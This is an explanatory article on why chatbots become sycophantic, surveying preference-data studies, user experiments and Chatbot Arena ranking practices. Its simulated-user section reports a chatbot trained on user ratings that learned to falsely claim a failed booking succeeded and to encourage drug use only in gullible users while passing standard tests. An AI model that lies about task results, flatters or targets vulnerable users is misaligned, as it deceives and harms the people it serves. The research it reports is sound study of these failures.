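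OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned to try some models on volunteers first and to emphasize long-term satisfaction more. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using such data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

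### Whether human preferences reward agreement

Researchers suspected human feedback of causing sycophancy well before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices with the others held constant. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, but the crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

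In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, though for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. None of these crowdworkers had stated the false belief, so the experiment measured whether a persuasive falsehood could fool them.

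Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to repeat the analysis on three datasets and also assess whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | Anthropic's dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
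|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Crowdworkers playing the user | Visitors to a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
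| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this conclusion less well, because the largest gap the paper lists for the site concerns moral claims that the grader considered wrong. That figure may rest on little more than 100 comparisons, though. Even a weak preference can matter. Shapira and colleagues calculated that training can magnify a slight bias in the labels.

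If preference data were the main cause of sycophancy, training on it should make models much more sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Three tests checked whether each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or flattered people who asked for advice. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every case, the model had already reached at least 92% of its later score by the time it had learned to imitate example answers.

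In OLMo 3, one of the three models, a later stage had a larger effect than preference training. The model echoed the user's opinion 79.6% of the time after learning from examples, 81.8% after preference training, and 93.5% after a final stage that included rewards from automatic checks.

These results weaken the case against preference data but don't refute it. The example answers that a model is trained to imitate can come from existing chatbots, as some of OpenAI's do. If human feedback had made those chatbots sycophantic, models that imitate them would become sycophantic before any preference training of their own. Yang and colleagues also studied models whose training data is public, and such models are a poor guide to how live ratings affect a commercial product.

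Replacing people with AI judges does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, emphasising them produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement.

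### What people think of flattering answers, and what they do next

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a chatbot that affirmed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others talked to one that did not. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot felt about 1 point more in the right than the others and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where most outside readers had judged the person to be wrong.

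People nevertheless trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher, and that it was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict. That omission may explain why users were less interested in making peace. Training on these quality ratings would reward the chatbot that made people less willing to apologise. However, the study measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many people went on to apologise. It also compared two chatbots, with no group that used neither.

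*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reported more reassuring results from an experiment that included a comparison group. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it, while others decided alone.

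Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to an ordinary chatbot narrowed the differences between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, even though the chatbot was much more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Most of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected the differences to grow. For example, if people who lean towards generosity give $8 on average and those who lean the other way give $2, flattery that pushed both groups further in the direction they already favoured would widen the $6 difference. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the differences less, but it still didn't leave people significantly further apart than those who had decided alone.

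The two studies are compatible. A flattering chatbot can still bring up facts about an investment that the user has overlooked. In a quarrel, the user most often overlooks the other person's point of view, which the affirming chatbot tended to leave out.

The studies seem to disagree about whether people like flattery, probably because they started with chatbots that were sycophantic to different degrees. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested both more and less sycophancy. They gave one language model four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the resulting chatbots.

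| Instructions | Correct after repeated pressure from a user | Average rating for respect, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 3.66 |
| None (the model's ordinary behaviour) | 59.6% | about 0.8 higher |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 44.7% | about 0.7 higher |
| Agree even at the expense of accuracy | 8.7% | 4.47 |

The accuracy figures come from a separate automated test, and the middle two ratings are statistically adjusted differences. People also rated the accurate chatbot about 0.6 points lower than the ordinary one for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. The two flattering chatbots did no better than the ordinary one on any of these ratings. In a second study, 198 people used the same four chatbots to improve emails, and the quality of the final emails hardly differed between chatbots.

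Users therefore seem content with roughly as much agreement as chatbots already offer. Ratings like these would discourage a developer from making a model more willing to disagree, but they would not reward unlimited flattery. Over-optimisation could still make a model more flattering than users like if the reward model scored extreme flattery even higher.

Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the chatbot's tone along with its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the accurate chatbot's tone rather than the disagreement itself. Developers could change the tone without giving up accuracy. But Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately in one experiment and, after accounting for it, still found a preference for the affirming answers.

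People can often tell when a chatbot is flattering them. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated strongly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than mildly sycophantic ones, a very large difference. Not everyone who notices flattery objects to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some ChatGPT users who no longer trusted its feedback and others who valued its support as a kind of therapy. Mistakes are harder to recognise than flattery. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices who solved problems with chatbots, said that wrong information was easy to spot for people who knew the field.

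### Training on simulated users

Prompts usually contain no information about the annotator who will judge the answer, so a model can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But when the user is the judge, their messages may reveal that they are lonely or easily persuaded. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to use such clues.

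The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and the researchers trained it on these ratings with KTO, a method that doesn't need comparisons between responses.

When all the simulated users were willing to reward harmful answers, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to give such answers. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the chatbot reported it, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

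The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in conversations that resembled therapy. These users' background information hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave good ratings to answers that encouraged behavior such as drug use. After training, the chatbot encouraged such behavior in these users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

Suppose 2 of 100 users are susceptible and each give 1 point for encouragement, while the other 98 each give 1 point for sound advice. A chatbot earns 98 points by giving everyone sound advice, 2 by encouraging everyone, and 100 by adapting its answer to the user. The extra 2 points were enough for training to produce the adaptive strategy.

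Such behaviour is hard to detect. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the test questions lacked the clues that triggered the harmful answers. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

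Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad answers. Their experiment shows what training can do with such ratings, but not how many real people give them. They consider it plausible that a small minority does, and in the experiment 2% was enough to affect training. The simulated conversations also lasted only one or two turns. A real customer would discover at the airport that the ticket didn't exist, and might then complain or stop using the product, which would give the developer a different signal. The researchers note that repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues' study as support from human judges, although the setup of its reading experiments later turned out to be faulty.

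### Public votes on chatbot answers

Chatbot Arena users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes and publishes a ranking. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to train for what voters like even if the votes never enter their training data.

Voters tend to favour long answers with a lot of formatting. Since 2024, the site's operators have offered a ranking that corrects for this by adding a term to the formula:

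P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q(A) − q(B) + w × difference in style)))

Here q is the strength of each model, and w is the effect of style, estimated from the votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a lead of 0.41 points. If A's answers are longer and the extra length accounts for 0.3 points of that lead, the corrected lead is 0.11, and A would win about 53% of votes between answers of equal length.

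The correction covers only what the operators measure, mainly length and the use of headings, bold text and lists. It doesn't remove the advantage that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for agreeable answers on the same site. It may also remove too much, because the formula attributes part of a voter's preference to length even when the voter may have chosen the longer answer for the warning that made it longer.

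In April 2025, the same month as the GPT-4o update, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a very high place on the site's ranking. An experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation had earned that place, not the version people could download. The experimental version's answers were long and full of emojis. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized version, and they tightened their rules. When they added the downloadable version, it ranked far lower. Outsiders could compare the two versions' answers but not their training, so they could not tell how much of the difference in ranking came from style.
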